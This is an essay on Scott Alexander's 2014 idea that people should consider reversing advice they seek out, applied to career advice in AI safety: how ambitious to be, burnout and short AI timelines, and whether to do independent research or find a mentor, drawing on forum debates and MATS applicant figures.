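# The Law of Equal and Opposite Advice in AI Safety Careers

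## The 2014 argument for reversing advice

The law of equal and opposite advice is the claim that for much advice, some people need it and others need its opposite, and that it often reaches the wrong people. The claim goes back to *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?*, which a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 24 March 2014. He suggested that people drawn to a piece of general advice should consider doing the opposite. The blog was a main meeting place of the rationalist community, an internet movement devoted to clearer reasoning. That community overlaps heavily with AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

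It also overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good, and a main source of career advice for people who want to work on AI safety. *Career advising*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes research into which careers do the most good from research into whether a career fits a particular person. The two are easy to mix up. On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with roots in EA that gives career advice and now concentrates on AI, Alex Lawsen described people who see technical AI safety research at the top of the organisation's list of careers and conclude that they have to do it. They may be right that more people should do it and still be a bad fit themselves. People in the field also give each other opposite advice on whether to be more ambitious, whether to do independent research or take a job,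 and whether to defer to experts or form one's own view.

### From bravery debates to a checklist

Alexander had already been working toward the idea in *All debates are bravery debates* (Alexander, 2013). He used "bravery debate" to mean an argument over which side is the brave minority and which is the comfortable orthodoxy. His first example was Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, which holds up selfishness as a moral ideal. He had disliked the book because the world seemed to him to have plenty of selfishness already (Alexander, 2013; read aloud in Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). Then a friend told him it had changed his life. The friend's family had taught him that enjoying himself at all made him a bad person, and the book led him to think his own happiness could sometimes count. He stood up to his family and still helped people when he wanted to. Alexander's second example was r/atheism,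 a Reddit forum notorious for crude mockery of religion. When its moderators tried to tone it down, some people began to explain what the old triumphalism had meant to them.

The same message can be obnoxious, or simply bad advice, for one person and vital for another. The 2014 post starts from this idea and gives pairs of opposite advice. Some people should stop being so hard on themselves, and others should stop making excuses. Some should watch their diet, while others should worry less about their weight before they develop shame and an eating disorder. Some need to notice when they make others uncomfortable, and some need to hear that most conversations go fine.

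People tend to form groups around one half of such a pair. Objectivists (followers of Rand's philosophy) push selfishness, while some religious groups and the EA movement push charity. Most of these groups want to change society as a whole, but Alexander observed that in the short run they mainly change their own members. Somebody who joins the Objectivists reads their blogs, hears many anecdotes about people who ruined themselves through altruism, and probably becomes more selfish.

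Whether that is a good result depends on who joined. Objectivism may be a successful support group, where people who neglect their own needs recognise the problem, find each other, and get healthier together. Or it may be a vicious cycle, where people who are already too selfish join to be selfish with a clear conscience and encourage each other, while the people Objectivism could have helped are in a charity group, pushing each other to greater self-sacrifice. Alexander thought that both happen but that the vicious cycle is usually more common, because it is much easier to join a group that celebrates your natural leanings than one that fights them. He had no data for this guess about recruitment, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

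He then recounted a conversation with a friend who was annoyed at a blog that scolded people for marrying thoughtlessly because divorce is easy. Alexander replied that such people exist, and that he met them and their children in treatment all the time. She agreed, but doubted that they were reading preachy conservative blogs about married life. He had no good answer, and began to worry that his own posts were "correct, but wrong relative to readers of my blog". He had the same worry about job advice. Impractical, artistic people will read books by other artistic people who urge them to follow their dreams, and hard-headed people will read about secure careers in business, so each group hears more of what it already believes.

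Hence the proposal. If you catch yourself enjoying an exhortation to take more risks, the fact that you went looking for it is some evidence that you are a risk-taker already and should be more careful. Alexander boiled this down to a checklist on Slate Star Codex, which in paraphrase runs:

1. Do roughly as many people need the opposite of this advice as need the advice itself?
2. Did you choose your way into its audience, say by being a fan of the blog, party or self-help movement that offers it?
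3. If so, the opposite may deserve at least equal consideration in your own case.

He exempted feedback aimed at one person and advice that suits nearly everybody. No one campaigns for more Russian roulette, for example, because it is a terrible idea for almost anyone, and reversing the standard advice against it could be fatal. He conceded that automatic reversal probably wouldn't work as written, and asked only that people consider reversing advice.

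The phrase "law of equal and opposite advice", a play on Newton's third law of motion, does not appear in the body of the post. It is unclear who coined it.

### How far selection can tilt an audience

Alexander gave no formula, but Bayes' rule supplies one. Call the selection ratio the number of times likelier a person who does not need the advice is to meet it than a person who does. Then:

odds that a reader needs the advice = odds in the population ÷ selection ratio

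In a hypothetical firm of 2,000 people, 1,000 are too cautious and would gain from taking more risks. A blog that encourages risk-taking reaches 10% of the cautious employees and 30% of the rest, so the selection ratio is 3. The blog therefore has 100 cautious readers and 300 others, which means only 25% of its readers need the advice, compared with half of the firm.

Now let 1,800 of the 2,000 be too cautious, and leave the blog's reach as it was. It gets to 180 of them and 60 of the others, so 75% of its readers still need what it preaches. Selection has done its work and the advice is still good for most of the audience. When 90% of a population needs some advice, the selection ratio has to exceed 9 before the needy become a minority of those who hear it. This is why the checklist's question about near-equal groups matters so much. (Ratios that high are not absurd. Alexander's own example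 was LGBTQ rights, where he thought the people who most need to learn and the people who most often hear about it barely overlap at all.)

The benefit to readers who need the advice can also be much larger or smaller than the harm to those who don't. Following the advice is worthwhile on average when the odds that a reader needs it exceed the ratio of harm to benefit. At odds of 1 to 3, the benefit has to be more than three times the harm. "Apply for one job that seems out of reach" might easily meet that condition, since an unneeded application takes only an afternoon, but "Resign and live on your savings" might not.

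In the support-group reading, the ratio drops below 1. If half of a population needs the advice, and those people are three times as likely as the rest to seek it out, then 75% of the audience needs it. A reader who reverses the advice on principle is then probably making a mistake.

All of this assumes that nothing else is known about the reader, but people do know things about themselves. Suppose one of the blog's readers has turned down three promotions out of nerves, and that such a history is four times as common among people who are too cautious as among the rest. The odds that this reader is too cautious rise from 1:3 to 4:3, or about 57%, so one piece of personal evidence outweighs the selection effect. This is also a decent reason to exempt personal feedback from reversal, provided that the person giving it has actually looked at the recipient's situation.

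Someone who doesn't need a piece of advice may not need its opposite either. Of the 400 readers in the earlier example, 100 should take more risks. Suppose that 200 of the others take about the right amount and 100 take too many. If everyone follows the blog, 100 people improve and 300 move the wrong way. If everyone reverses it, a different 100 improve and 300 move the wrong way. Ignoring the advice is better than either, at least if all the gains and losses are the same size. For reversing it to be better than ignoring it, the people who need the opposite have to outnumber everyone else combined. Alexander's checklist compares the people who need the advice with the people who need its opposite, but it leaves out people who are fine as they are.

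The opposite of a piece of advice is not always obvious. A commenter called "anon" raised this on Slate Star Codex, and Jeff Kaufman suggested seeing which way the advice pushes you on a given decision, then going the other way. "Anon" answered that real decisions are rarely between X and Y, and more often between X and the rest of the alphabet. Kaufman thought his procedure covered that case too. It does, but only by ruling something out. For example, one of Alexander's pairs contrasts the dream of becoming a professional cosplayer with petroleum engineering, but a person who decides against cosplay still has every other occupation to choose from.

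### Who takes up general advice

The best evidence on how large the selection ratio is in practice comes from health. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019), Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif report a randomized trial with nearly 5,000 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. They offered a random subset a wellness programme with health screening, activities and financial incentives, and had data on people's medical spending and habits from before it began. The employees who took up the offer had already been spending less on medical care and behaving more healthily than those who didn't. The programme raised screening rates, but after more than two years the researchers found no significant effect on total medical spending or other health behaviours.

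This is the pattern Alexander described, measured better than anecdotes allow. The setting is still quite different from a blog, because the employer brought the programme to people and paid them to join, whereas a blog's readers come looking for it. Low medical spending is also only a rough sign that somebody doesn't need a wellness programme.

In the comments on his own post, Alexander described a similar pattern at the inpatient psychiatric ward where he worked. The patients who refused help were often too psychotic to think anything was wrong, or too depressed to believe anything could improve. Those who begged to stay tended to be avoiding the police, poverty or a bad home, or were overenthusiastic about their first day of therapy. Many patients fell in between, but he had the definite impression that wanting a psychiatrist can be negatively correlated with needing one. The ward kept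 people for only a few days, so he never learned which patients did better in the long run.

A commenter called Adelene replied that Alexander was looking at a selected sample. People whom the system is likely to hurt usually know it and stay away, and people whom it is likely to help mostly get that help earlier, so a doctor on an inpatient ward meets neither. This seems right, and selection can also create a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. If people arrive on a ward either because they asked for help or because they were so ill that somebody else brought them, those who never asked will look sicker than those who did, even if asking and illness are unrelated outside the ward. Alexander's observation may therefore be accurate about his patients but weak evidence about the public.

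Advice does sometimes reach the people who need it. The friend who loved *Atlas Shrugged* is one case. Kate Donovan, who identified herself in the comments as the friend from the marriage conversation, supplied several more. She knew people who had believed they had to stay with a partner until they realised the relationship was abusive, or read something that persuaded them divorce did not make them bad. She had not heard similar stories from people who had decided to put more weight on lasting relationships, who had more often changed their minds through introspection. Donovan warned that this might just reflect her circle of friends, but that circle was also the audience for her Facebook posts, so it is the right group for judging whether *her* advice was reaching the right people.

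Even the example that Alexander found unanswerable is open to doubt. Alex Mennen, another commenter, expected readers of preachy conservative blogs to be slightly more reckless about marriage than average, because they face pressure to marry and pressure not to have sex beforehand. If so, the scolding blog was reaching people who needed it. Mennen's only evidence was a vague memory of divorce statistics, so both views are guesses. Still, Alexander had called his friend's version obviously true, and Mennen needed only a few lines to give a plausible reason that the ratio could fall on the other side of 1.

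### Objections to reversing advice

Several people immediately noticed that the rule applies to itself. Fnord joked in the comments on Slate Star Codex that reversing the advice to reverse advice means you should take advice more seriously and be less contrarian. B_For_Bandana made the same joke more pointedly, arguing that the blog's readers already value self-criticism to an unhealthy degree and would encourage each other to criticize themselves even more, while the people who could use the warning would never hear it.

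This objection is logically weak. It defeats the rule "always reverse tempting advice", but not the milder "consider the opposite", which a reader can question and still keep. It holds up fairly well as a prediction about the audience. One commenter had always considered it a flaw to define oneself against one's surroundings, having been conservative at a hippie school and a champion of practical careers among art students, but was now starting to see it as a possible strength. The post had given a contrarian a flattering view of contrarianism, which is the danger it was about.

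BenSix worried that people would use reversal as an excuse. A person who dislikes the advice they keep getting can claim that it must be feeding their temptations, reverse it, and do what they wanted to do all along. Alexander's test depends on which advice attracts a person, but the same advice can attract people for different reasons. Somebody may read about discipline because they love feeling disciplined, or because they missed four deadlines and are frightened. Another commenter, Rachael, wondered whether she was too soft or too hard on herself, and suspected she was both, at different times. If that is common, dividing people into those who need the advice and those who need its opposite is a simplification.

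The commenter Ialdabaoth grew up hearing contradictory maxims. When Ialdabaoth began to abandon a failing effort, people would say to try, try again. When the renewed effort also failed, the same people would say that insanity is doing the same thing over and over and expecting a different result. When Ialdabaoth stopped to look for a different approach, the advice was that you miss every shot you don't take. Ialdabaoth's habit of answering each maxim with its reverse "won me no friends and much punishment". Reversing advice is useless to someone in that position, because they will soon hear the opposite advice anyway. Ialdabaoth also objected to the exemption for personal feedback, arguing that such feedback is safe only if the people giving it want you to succeed.

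Good intentions may not be enough to make advice useful. *The Problem with Giving Advice*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, gives the example of a runner who has stopped improving and asks a faster runner for help. The faster runner broke through a similar plateau with more high-intensity intervals, and recommends those. But the slower runner is stuck because of overtraining, and the advice will probably cause an injury. The faster runner meant well and was advising one person, not a self-selected audience, but gave the advice that they themselves would have needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and LessWrong's founder, similarly complained in *Beware of Other-Optimizing* that aspiring rationalists vastly overestimate their ability to improve other people's lives, and that self-help writers promise amazing results from whatever happened to work for them. Alexander's checklist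 would not reveal either problem, since it only covers how the listener came to hear the advice.

A more basic objection is that a push in either direction swaps one bias for another, and people need a better rule for deciding. Randy M sketched one for Ialdabaoth's problem, in which people first work out why they failed. If something unforeseen got in the way, they change the strategy. If they didn't put in enough effort, they try again. If the task is very hard, they ask whether the reward justifies the odds. This rule is clearly better than following or reversing either maxim, but Randy M also recognized that a rule covering every case is too long to motivate anyone as a motto.

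Others proposed describing the target instead of the direction. Sniffnoy thought this ought to be possible, and Daniel Speyer admired the Talmud for giving actual numbers, since readers can tell whether they are above or below a number. Speyer then tried it on the examples in Alexander's post and mostly couldn't do it. It is hard to say, for example, how many hours a week of living for others is too many. The objection is correct, and advice reversal adds nothing where someone has a rule that describes the target, but for a good deal of life nobody has such a rule yet.

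People who give advice can avoid some of this by informing instead of persuading. One commenter on *The Problem with Giving Advice* describes the range of reasonable opinions to friends and lets them choose. The commenter admits that this sometimes backfires, because a fair summary of one side sounds absurd to people already committed to the other, and says it works best with friends who are already curious and thoughtful.

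Scott Young's blog post *Advice Reversals* (2016) discusses advice that turns from good to bad depending on a person's situation. Young warns against trusting advice because the giver resembles you on the surface, since the deeper reasons it worked may not carry over. He says the surest check is to try the advice yourself. The slower runner would have learned more from two weeks of harder or easier training than from reasoning about who reads running blogs. Young cautions that self-experiment is limited in scope, and is not much use when you have to choose now and cannot go back to try the other options.

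## Ambition or modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that many capable people aim too low because they are afraid of failing, a problem he called "anxious underconfidence". He had just talked to someone who wanted experience at a start-up before founding one, and who had programmed in every previous job but wouldn't call themselves a programmer. They thought they needed three months of practice before interviewing for a job. Yudkowsky told them to try one interview and see how it went before planning anything complicated.

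His general rule is not to assume you can't do something when you can easily find out. Here the interview takes perhaps a day and the practice about 60 working days, so going to the interview first saves time on average if the chance of passing is better than about 1 in 60 (provided a failed interview doesn't count against the applicant later). He gave similar advice to someone who liked physics but had chosen nursing because they were sure they could succeed at it. He told them that people who never fail are only trying things that are too easy.

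Yudkowsky also blamed what he called status regulation, the resentment people feel when someone aims higher than their current status seems to allow. A newcomer who sets out to do something important gets asked who they think they are, while someone who does much less than they could is rarely criticized for it.

Yudkowsky estimated that about 90% of his recent in-person advice had told people to be less underconfident and reach higher, and about 10% had warned against overconfidence. That ratio doesn't show how many people needed each kind of advice. It also covers only people who discussed their plans with him, and confident people presumably have less reason to do that. One reader thought overconfidence was far more common, arguing that if half of people are 90% sure of something and the other half are 90% sure of the opposite, people are too confident on average. Another reader replied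 that different groups can have opposite biases, and that Yudkowsky considered internet commenters overconfident.

This is plausible, but it makes the advice "be more confident" hard to use for anyone who can't tell which group they are in. The low-effort test avoids this problem, because one interview is as informative for an overconfident applicant as for an underconfident one.

### An adviser's case for aiming higher

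Matt Beard, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, went much further in *Our Levels of Ambition Should Match the Problems We're Solving*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written in a personal capacity. He drew on an interview in which Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the EA movement, said that "people systematically aren't ambitious enough, so the answer is almost always yes".

Beard had held about 500 advising calls in the past year, in which he would tell people to choose an important problem, get good at the skills it needs and become known for them. People most often responded by asking how good and how well known they had to be, and how many hours of practice it would take. He sympathised, but he was "desperate for altruistic people to be more ambitious", for three reasons. Most people have no idea how much harder top performers push themselves. Most of those top performers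 pursue status, wealth or luxuries. And ambition should match the scale of the problem, so people who care about the world's largest problems should aim much higher and work much harder than average. He also thought ambition was quite malleable, and suggested finding ambitious friends, stating goals openly and protecting blocks of time for projects.

The argument about scale shows that each bit of progress on a larger problem is more valuable, but not how much extra progress you would make by working a sixtieth hour each week or pursuing a bigger goal. The 500 calls also don't show that the callers lacked ambition, since someone who asks how many hours a skill takes may be timid or may just be planning their time.

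Beard was most frustrated by a lack of ambition among people who work on AI, some of whom see a real chance of catastrophe within five to ten years. C. S. Lewis wrote in 1948 that if the atomic bomb came, people should be doing "sensible and human things" when it did. Beard thought this was good advice for most people but unacceptable for those trying to influence AI, who should be "fighting like hell" because so few people get the chance to influence it.

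Beard ended the post by cautioning that burnout is real and horrible, and that an hour of practice a day for a year is worth more than a couple of frantic weekends. He had held up Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as an example of drive, but he added that for every Huang, a thousand failed founders wrecked their marriages for nothing. He also noted that some readers might need the opposite advice, so it could help to ask peers or mentors whether their ambition is well calibrated.

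### Hours, goals, risk and judgment

One commenter objected to the post's "glorification of unbalanced lives", such as the engineers around Huang who were ready to sacrifice their sanity. In their first few years in EA, the commenter had tried to value their own happiness only as a means of doing more good, and "it was a disaster". They now kept their ambition lower than it could be, and liked it that way. Beard replied that his last section addressed these concerns, but the commenter had already admitted to not reading the whole post. Any advice that leaves its warnings until the end has this problem, because readers who are put off by the examples or eager to start work may stop before they reach them.

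A commenter, Mo, agreed with most of the advice but thought trust, coordination and good judgment were scarcer than individual drive. Mo also worried that impressionable young readers would copy the wrong traits from Huang, who berated employees, and from Lyndon Johnson, who rose by lying and manipulating people. A college student replied that this was exactly what had felt off. Beard largely agreed, and said he wanted people to make judgment and cooperation part of being ambitious. But he also thought a post about altruists such as Fred Hollows, who enabled millions of cataract operations, would have drawn far less interest outside EA. He's probably right, which means the versions of this advice that reach the most people have the worst role models.

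Others pointed out that "more ambitious" can mean several things. One commenter estimated that working longer hours could at most double or triple a person's output, while aiming higher could easily multiply it by ten. Huang worked long days, but he also pushed Nvidia beyond graphics cards into every kind of computing. A more sceptical reader doubted that ambition alone often quadruples anyone's income, and thought choosing a better speciality was more likely to do so.

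Long hours can even make people's goals less ambitious. A commenter who had worked 60 to 70 hours a week said their attention narrowed, "as if you have blinders". Friends of theirs had set out to work on ageing and ended up in lab automation, or had meant to work on the safety of AI systems that interact with each other and started a software company instead. Someone else suggested sprinting for a quarter, then taking a week to look for flaws in the plan before the next sprint.

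An older 80,000 Hours article, *Be more ambitious*, praised Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for taking the idea of becoming a billionaire more seriously than 99% of its readers. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. The article also argues that nearly all the expected value of a career lies in the unlikely, very good outcomes. That is a decent way to think about risk in a job application, where the worst result is a rejection, but it's dangerous when the possible harm is also large, especially if it falls on other people.

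Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, gave a more careful version of this advice on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. His lesson was that "you can just do things", and he advised saying yes to things that seem scary as long as the downside is pretty low. He described himself as a perfectionist who often didn't want to start, a habit he broke by writing a blog post every day for a month. A few months after he joined DeepMind as a researcher, the head of his team stepped down, and he took over without knowing whether he would be any good at it. If he had done badly, he said, he would have stepped down and somebody else would have led the team.

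Asked how he had achieved so much by 26, Nanda said it was "mostly luck". He had entered his field when it was tiny and about to grow, so he quickly became one of its most experienced people. His career is therefore weaker evidence for the advice, since podcasts rarely interview people who said yes just as often but joined a field that shrank. The low-downside condition holds up better because it doesn't depend on luck. When he first tried AI safety, he did three internships during a gap year and reasoned that he could leave if it was terrible.

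### Burnout and short timelines

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had given nearly the opposite of Beard's advice in 2023. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes, he warned people who worry about AI against a "time to be a hero" attitude. His slogan was "Jog, don't sprint", and he recommended finding a nice job and working about as hard as you would at any other. He thought that whether people achieve nothing or an enormous amount depends on which job they choose, how good they are at it and how good their judgment is. He said that going all in threatens mental health, open-mindedness and decision-making, and that he had seen this happen.

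Burnout is the obvious risk of advice to be ambitious, but it's a weaker objection than it looks if we count only hours. Someone who goes from 40 hours a week to 60 ends up working fewer total hours only if burnout keeps them out of work for more than a third of the time, which is four months in a year or a full year in three. That can happen, though it's unclear how often. This calculation excludes the misery of burnout and assumes that the sixtieth hour is as productive as the first. Karnofsky's worry about judgment also applies even if nobody burns out.

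Elias Schmied (2026) argues in *A simple argument for trying less hard* that people who try to improve the long-term future should, all else being equal, try less hard. They are often unsure whether their work does good or harm. AI safety research can speed up AI development, for example, and bad regulation can make things worse. This uncertainty makes clear thinking important, but trying very hard encourages motivated reasoning and leaves less time to reflect.

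Schmied quotes Karnofsky as thinking that the odds of his own work being good are probably worse than 51 to 49. If a project has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is only 2% of what it would be if success were certain. Doubling the hours spent on it would double that value, but lowering the chance of doing good by one percentage point would reduce it to zero. If the chance of doing good were 90%, the same one-point drop would reduce the expected value by only 2.5%, and the extra hours would be well worth it. The argument is therefore much stronger for AI policy than for, say, handing out malaria nets.

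Schmied gives little evidence for the size of the distortion and admits not knowing how hard people in these fields already try. One commenter noted that careful reflection is a way of trying hard, and that the argument is really against charging in a fixed direction. This seems right, and it turns the conclusion into advice about where to direct effort, which Beard could accept.

People who expect transformative AI within a few years often think the usual limits no longer apply. *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, a LessWrong post, mentions people who put parts of normal life on hold because they consider AI an emergency. In *Live like you only have 10 years left*, Rafael Ruiz defends living this way, with more urgency and less time for weddings and pubs. He was replying to *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* by his friend Sarah, who thinks people should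 work fast on AI risk but not live that way. She fears that a constant countdown would keep her from fully sharing her friends' joys and griefs and push her into impulsive decisions. Sarah appeals to the same passage from Lewis that Beard rejects for people in AI.

Ruiz was wary of posting because he thought he was contradicting the community's advice about burnout. A commenter was surprised, because they thought "you need to try harder" was already the mainstream message. This is a bravery debate in Alexander's sense, and it suggests that people can't reliably tell which message their own community needs more of. Another commenter, writing from experience, warned that the fast life closely resembles mania or hypomania in bipolar disorder. A feeling of special importance is hard to recognise as a delusion when your work really might affect the future of humanity. Someone with a history of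 bipolar disorder has a strong reason to ignore Ruiz's advice, whatever the average reader needs.

The premise about time is also questionable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability that advanced AI arrives soon from how much difference effort would make if it did. If you put the chance of a three-year timeline at 20%, planning for that case alone makes sense only if effort matters more than four times as much there as in the other 80%. Panic can also lead people to choose worse work. In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, an organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, describes recruits who lose patience with protests and dream of a viral video instead. They accuse the organiser of not taking the problem seriously because the group's strategy runs three to six years longer than theirs.

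### Whether the audience is already driven

MacAskill's answer, "almost always yes", implies that the first condition on Alexander's checklist, that roughly as many people need the opposite advice, does not hold. If MacAskill is right, only a very high selection ratio could make the message wrong for most of an audience. The forum's readers chose to be there, so whether the message is wrong for most of them depends on how much more driven they are than everyone else.

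AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers about 250 people active in EA and 125 AI alignment researchers, nearly all of whom the company recruited through LessWrong and the EA Forum. Both groups scored significantly higher than the general population on conscientiousness and on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. *EA Survey: Personality traits in the EA community* uses a larger sample of about 1,500 people from 2018 and compares them with people of the same age and sex. Men in this sample aged 21 to 30 were only 0.18 standard deviations more conscientious than their peers.

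If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts about 57% of these men above the median for their peers. If everyone below the median needs a push, the selection ratio is about 1.3. At that ratio, 87% of the audience would need more ambition if 90% of the population did, and 43% would if half the population did. On these numbers, self-selection matters much less than the disagreement about how many people need the advice, and MacAskill's claim about that is an impression.

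The estimate is rough because the 2018 questions measured whether people were dependable and self-disciplined or disorganised and careless, which has more to do with diligence than with the size of their goals. The survey also covers the movement as a whole, and the people in it who click on a post about ambition may be more driven than the rest. Nanda, who brought up the law of equal and opposite advice himself, expects people to lean towards doing more of what they already overdo, but he was a hesitant perfectionist who found the push he needed.

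The men in the 2018 survey were clearly less neurotic than their peers. AE Studio found the opposite for its groups, perhaps because it used different questions and only included people who spend at least five hours a week on an EA cause. AE Studio suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion may draw people to these causes and keep them from bold, risky work. If that's correct, a typical reader of Beard's post is diligent and anxious, and should probably ignore what he says about working harder but take his advice to aim higher.

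## Independent research or a job

John Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant for AI alignment research about a year later. Alignment is the part of AI safety aimed at making AI systems do what people want. In 2021 he wrote a guide for people considering independent research. Independent researchers set their own agenda, have no employer or supervisor, and usually live on grants.

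Wentworth argued that alignment suited independent researchers because it had no settled framework. People in the field disagreed about which problems mattered and even how to describe them. He compared it to optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Such a field needs new ways of framing its problems, and people committed to a senior researcher's agenda are less likely to find them.

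Wentworth described his own working life (about $90,000 that year, problems of his own choosing, almost no bureaucracy) and said the guide was for anyone whose reaction was "Where can I sign up?" Alexander would treat the same reaction as a reason to consider the opposite. Both can be right, because people who love choosing their own problems will probably keep going through years of working alone but may still choose bad problems. Wentworth partly addressed this by writing mainly for people who already had the technical skills, which he thought probably meant graduate level.

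One reader, who had just given notice at work and had about three years of savings, asked how to find out quickly whether he was suited to independent research. An older independent researcher told him to skim a range of research agendas and ask himself which looked most promising. If they all looked equally promising, he probably wasn't suited to working alone. This takes a few days and tests his judgment, which he can't infer from his enthusiasm.

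Wentworth also assumed that his readers weren't aiming for minor contributions. A commenter who had become a full-time independent researcher replied that a minor contribution was just what he had aimed for. He took up alignment as a hobby and blogged about ideas that turned out to be bad. Later he had better ideas, and he got funding after a first rejection. He told readers with impostor syndrome not to let Wentworth scare them off.

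### The case for a mentor

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) gives people with little research experience nearly the opposite advice. Ngo, then at OpenAI, wrote that "alignment is mentorship-constrained". He said beginners' main priority should be finding the best mentor they can, perhaps in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company. He saw many junior researchers who wanted to do "conceptual research", and warned them to assume it was useless until it led to code or proofs.

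He made an exception for people who start doing great work without a mentor. He said anyone excited by that should feel free to try, but should pick research with fast feedback. Wentworth's kind of work rarely gives fast feedback, since it can take years to learn whether a new way of framing a problem was any good.

The two also disagreed about the research itself. Ngo listed Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions" among the directions that newcomers overrate. If you think existing methods are promising, you have a lot to learn from the people who use them, but if you think the whole field is confused, you may mostly learn its confusions from an apprenticeship. Knowing whether you are timid or headstrong won't settle this disagreement, because it is about alignment.

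Ngo reduced the disagreement by pointing out that most of the best mentors don't work on alignment. You could learn to run experiments from one of them and still choose your own problems later, but you risk getting stuck on theirs. A seventh-year PhD student warned Wentworth's readers against ending up, as they had, with a thesis unlikely to be of any use for alignment.

### Funding, mentors and hiring in 2026

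Wentworth's main funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, was complaining in 2021 that it had too few good projects to fund. It usually replied to applicants within a month. The field still has plenty of money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, from late 2025, reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Some of that went to individual researchers.

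Senior people's time has become scarce. Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. In January 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said hiring managers tell him they have the money and a clear need but can't find people who meet their bar. One manager at Anthropic had 18 people reporting to them. A new employee therefore has to be worth the extra supervision, and ideally able to supervise others soon.

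MATS heard much the same in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations without time to train juniors look for people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. MATS trains people, so it has an interest in finding a training gap, but the complaint came from employers. Their reliance on recommendations is a second reason for Ngo's advice, because a mentor can vouch for you as well as teach you. Someone who has worked alone for two years may have learned just as much but have nobody to confirm it.

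AI is changing which junior researchers employers want. The interviewees expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They found that senior engineers notice badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, which would make Wentworth's readers more employable. Kidd still advised strong experimenters against dropping their work to invent a new paradigm. In his experience, people who succeed at that usually have a research PhD or have spent years around other alignment researchers.

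### Twenty times as many applicants

Transformer also reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Kidd estimated growth of 1.4 to 1.7 times a year, or 2.7 to 4.9 times over three years. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026, so the number less than doubled in two years. The twentyfold figure could still be right if the starting point was very low. The programme began with a pilot of about five people and no open applications, and twentyfold growth to summer 2025's 1,454 applications would imply about 73 three years earlier.

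The number of places has grown more slowly than the number of applicants, as a comparison of MATS's *Summer 2025* with MATS's *Summer 2026* shows:

| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed applications | 1,454 | 2,210 | +52% |
| Fellows | 98 | 120 | +22% |
| Mentors | 57 | 100 | +75% |
| Applications per place | 15 | 18 | +24% |

"Find a mentor" has therefore become harder advice to follow, at least through MATS, even though the number of mentors grew faster than anything else in the table. But the figures don't show how many applicants would do better alone, or how many people who need a mentor never apply. Some of the growth in applications may just come from advertising, which MATS had recently started. Applying to MATS also doesn't mean someone prefers a job to independent research. Fellows live on grants and do their own projects with a mentor's help, and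 Kidd counts some former fellows who became grant-funded independent researchers as successes. MATS is also recruiting up to 30 residents a year, who plan their own blocks of research and report to their peers.

A rejection is weak evidence that you need different advice. MATS (2026) found that the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Coding test scores predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. These figures probably understate how useful the applications are, since mentors only rated the people MATS admitted, most of whom had strong applications. Still, a programme that rejects about 95% of applicants on evidence this noisy must turn away many good researchers.

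The growth in applications also means that the right general advice can change even when its readers stay the same. In 2021 a funder was short of good projects, so "write up your ideas and apply for a grant" was decent advice for a technically skilled stranger. By 2026 that stranger was competing with far more people and needed a reference. So the answer to the first question on Alexander's checklist, about how many people need the opposite advice, can change within a few years. Wentworth's guide is still online, and its account of the funding market will mislead readers who take it as current, even if the guide's advice suits their temperament.

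### Advice against the usual path

In November 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent about a decade on what he considers the core problems of alignment, published advice for people who want to solve them. He said the guide wasn't for people mainly looking for a job. In his view, the most important problems are hard to explain to outsiders, so people who work on them get less funding, less mentoring and fewer positions. He suggested doing some more conventional work alongside to make up for this, and keeping the option to leave. He would rather people openly decide that the sacrifice is too great than take a loosely related job and persuade themselves that it addresses the core problems.

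This is a sensible way to label advice. General advice to be brave would attract people who like to feel brave, but a list of downsides gives them a reason to stop. The list works less well on readers who enjoy sacrifice, and readers can't tell from it whether he is right about which problems matter.

Chris Clay argued in 2025 that the field's training programmes are too focused on producing researchers. Clay knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of which were for people who wanted to do something other than research. Someone at the 94th percentile in research might be at the 99th in advocacy, but a research fellowship would turn them away before anyone found out. Clay reported that the field's leaders mostly agreed that other roles were a higher priority for recruitment.

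Clay asked readers to imagine that a former MATS fellow who had become a research manager and an MBA who had managed people at a tech company both applied for a senior management job. Clay thought employers would wrongly see the former fellow as more committed to the cause. A commenter with a lot of hiring experience would also choose the former fellow, but because they could teach a researcher to manage people and couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed. This is a good objection for jobs that involve directing research, but a weak one for media work or lobbying.

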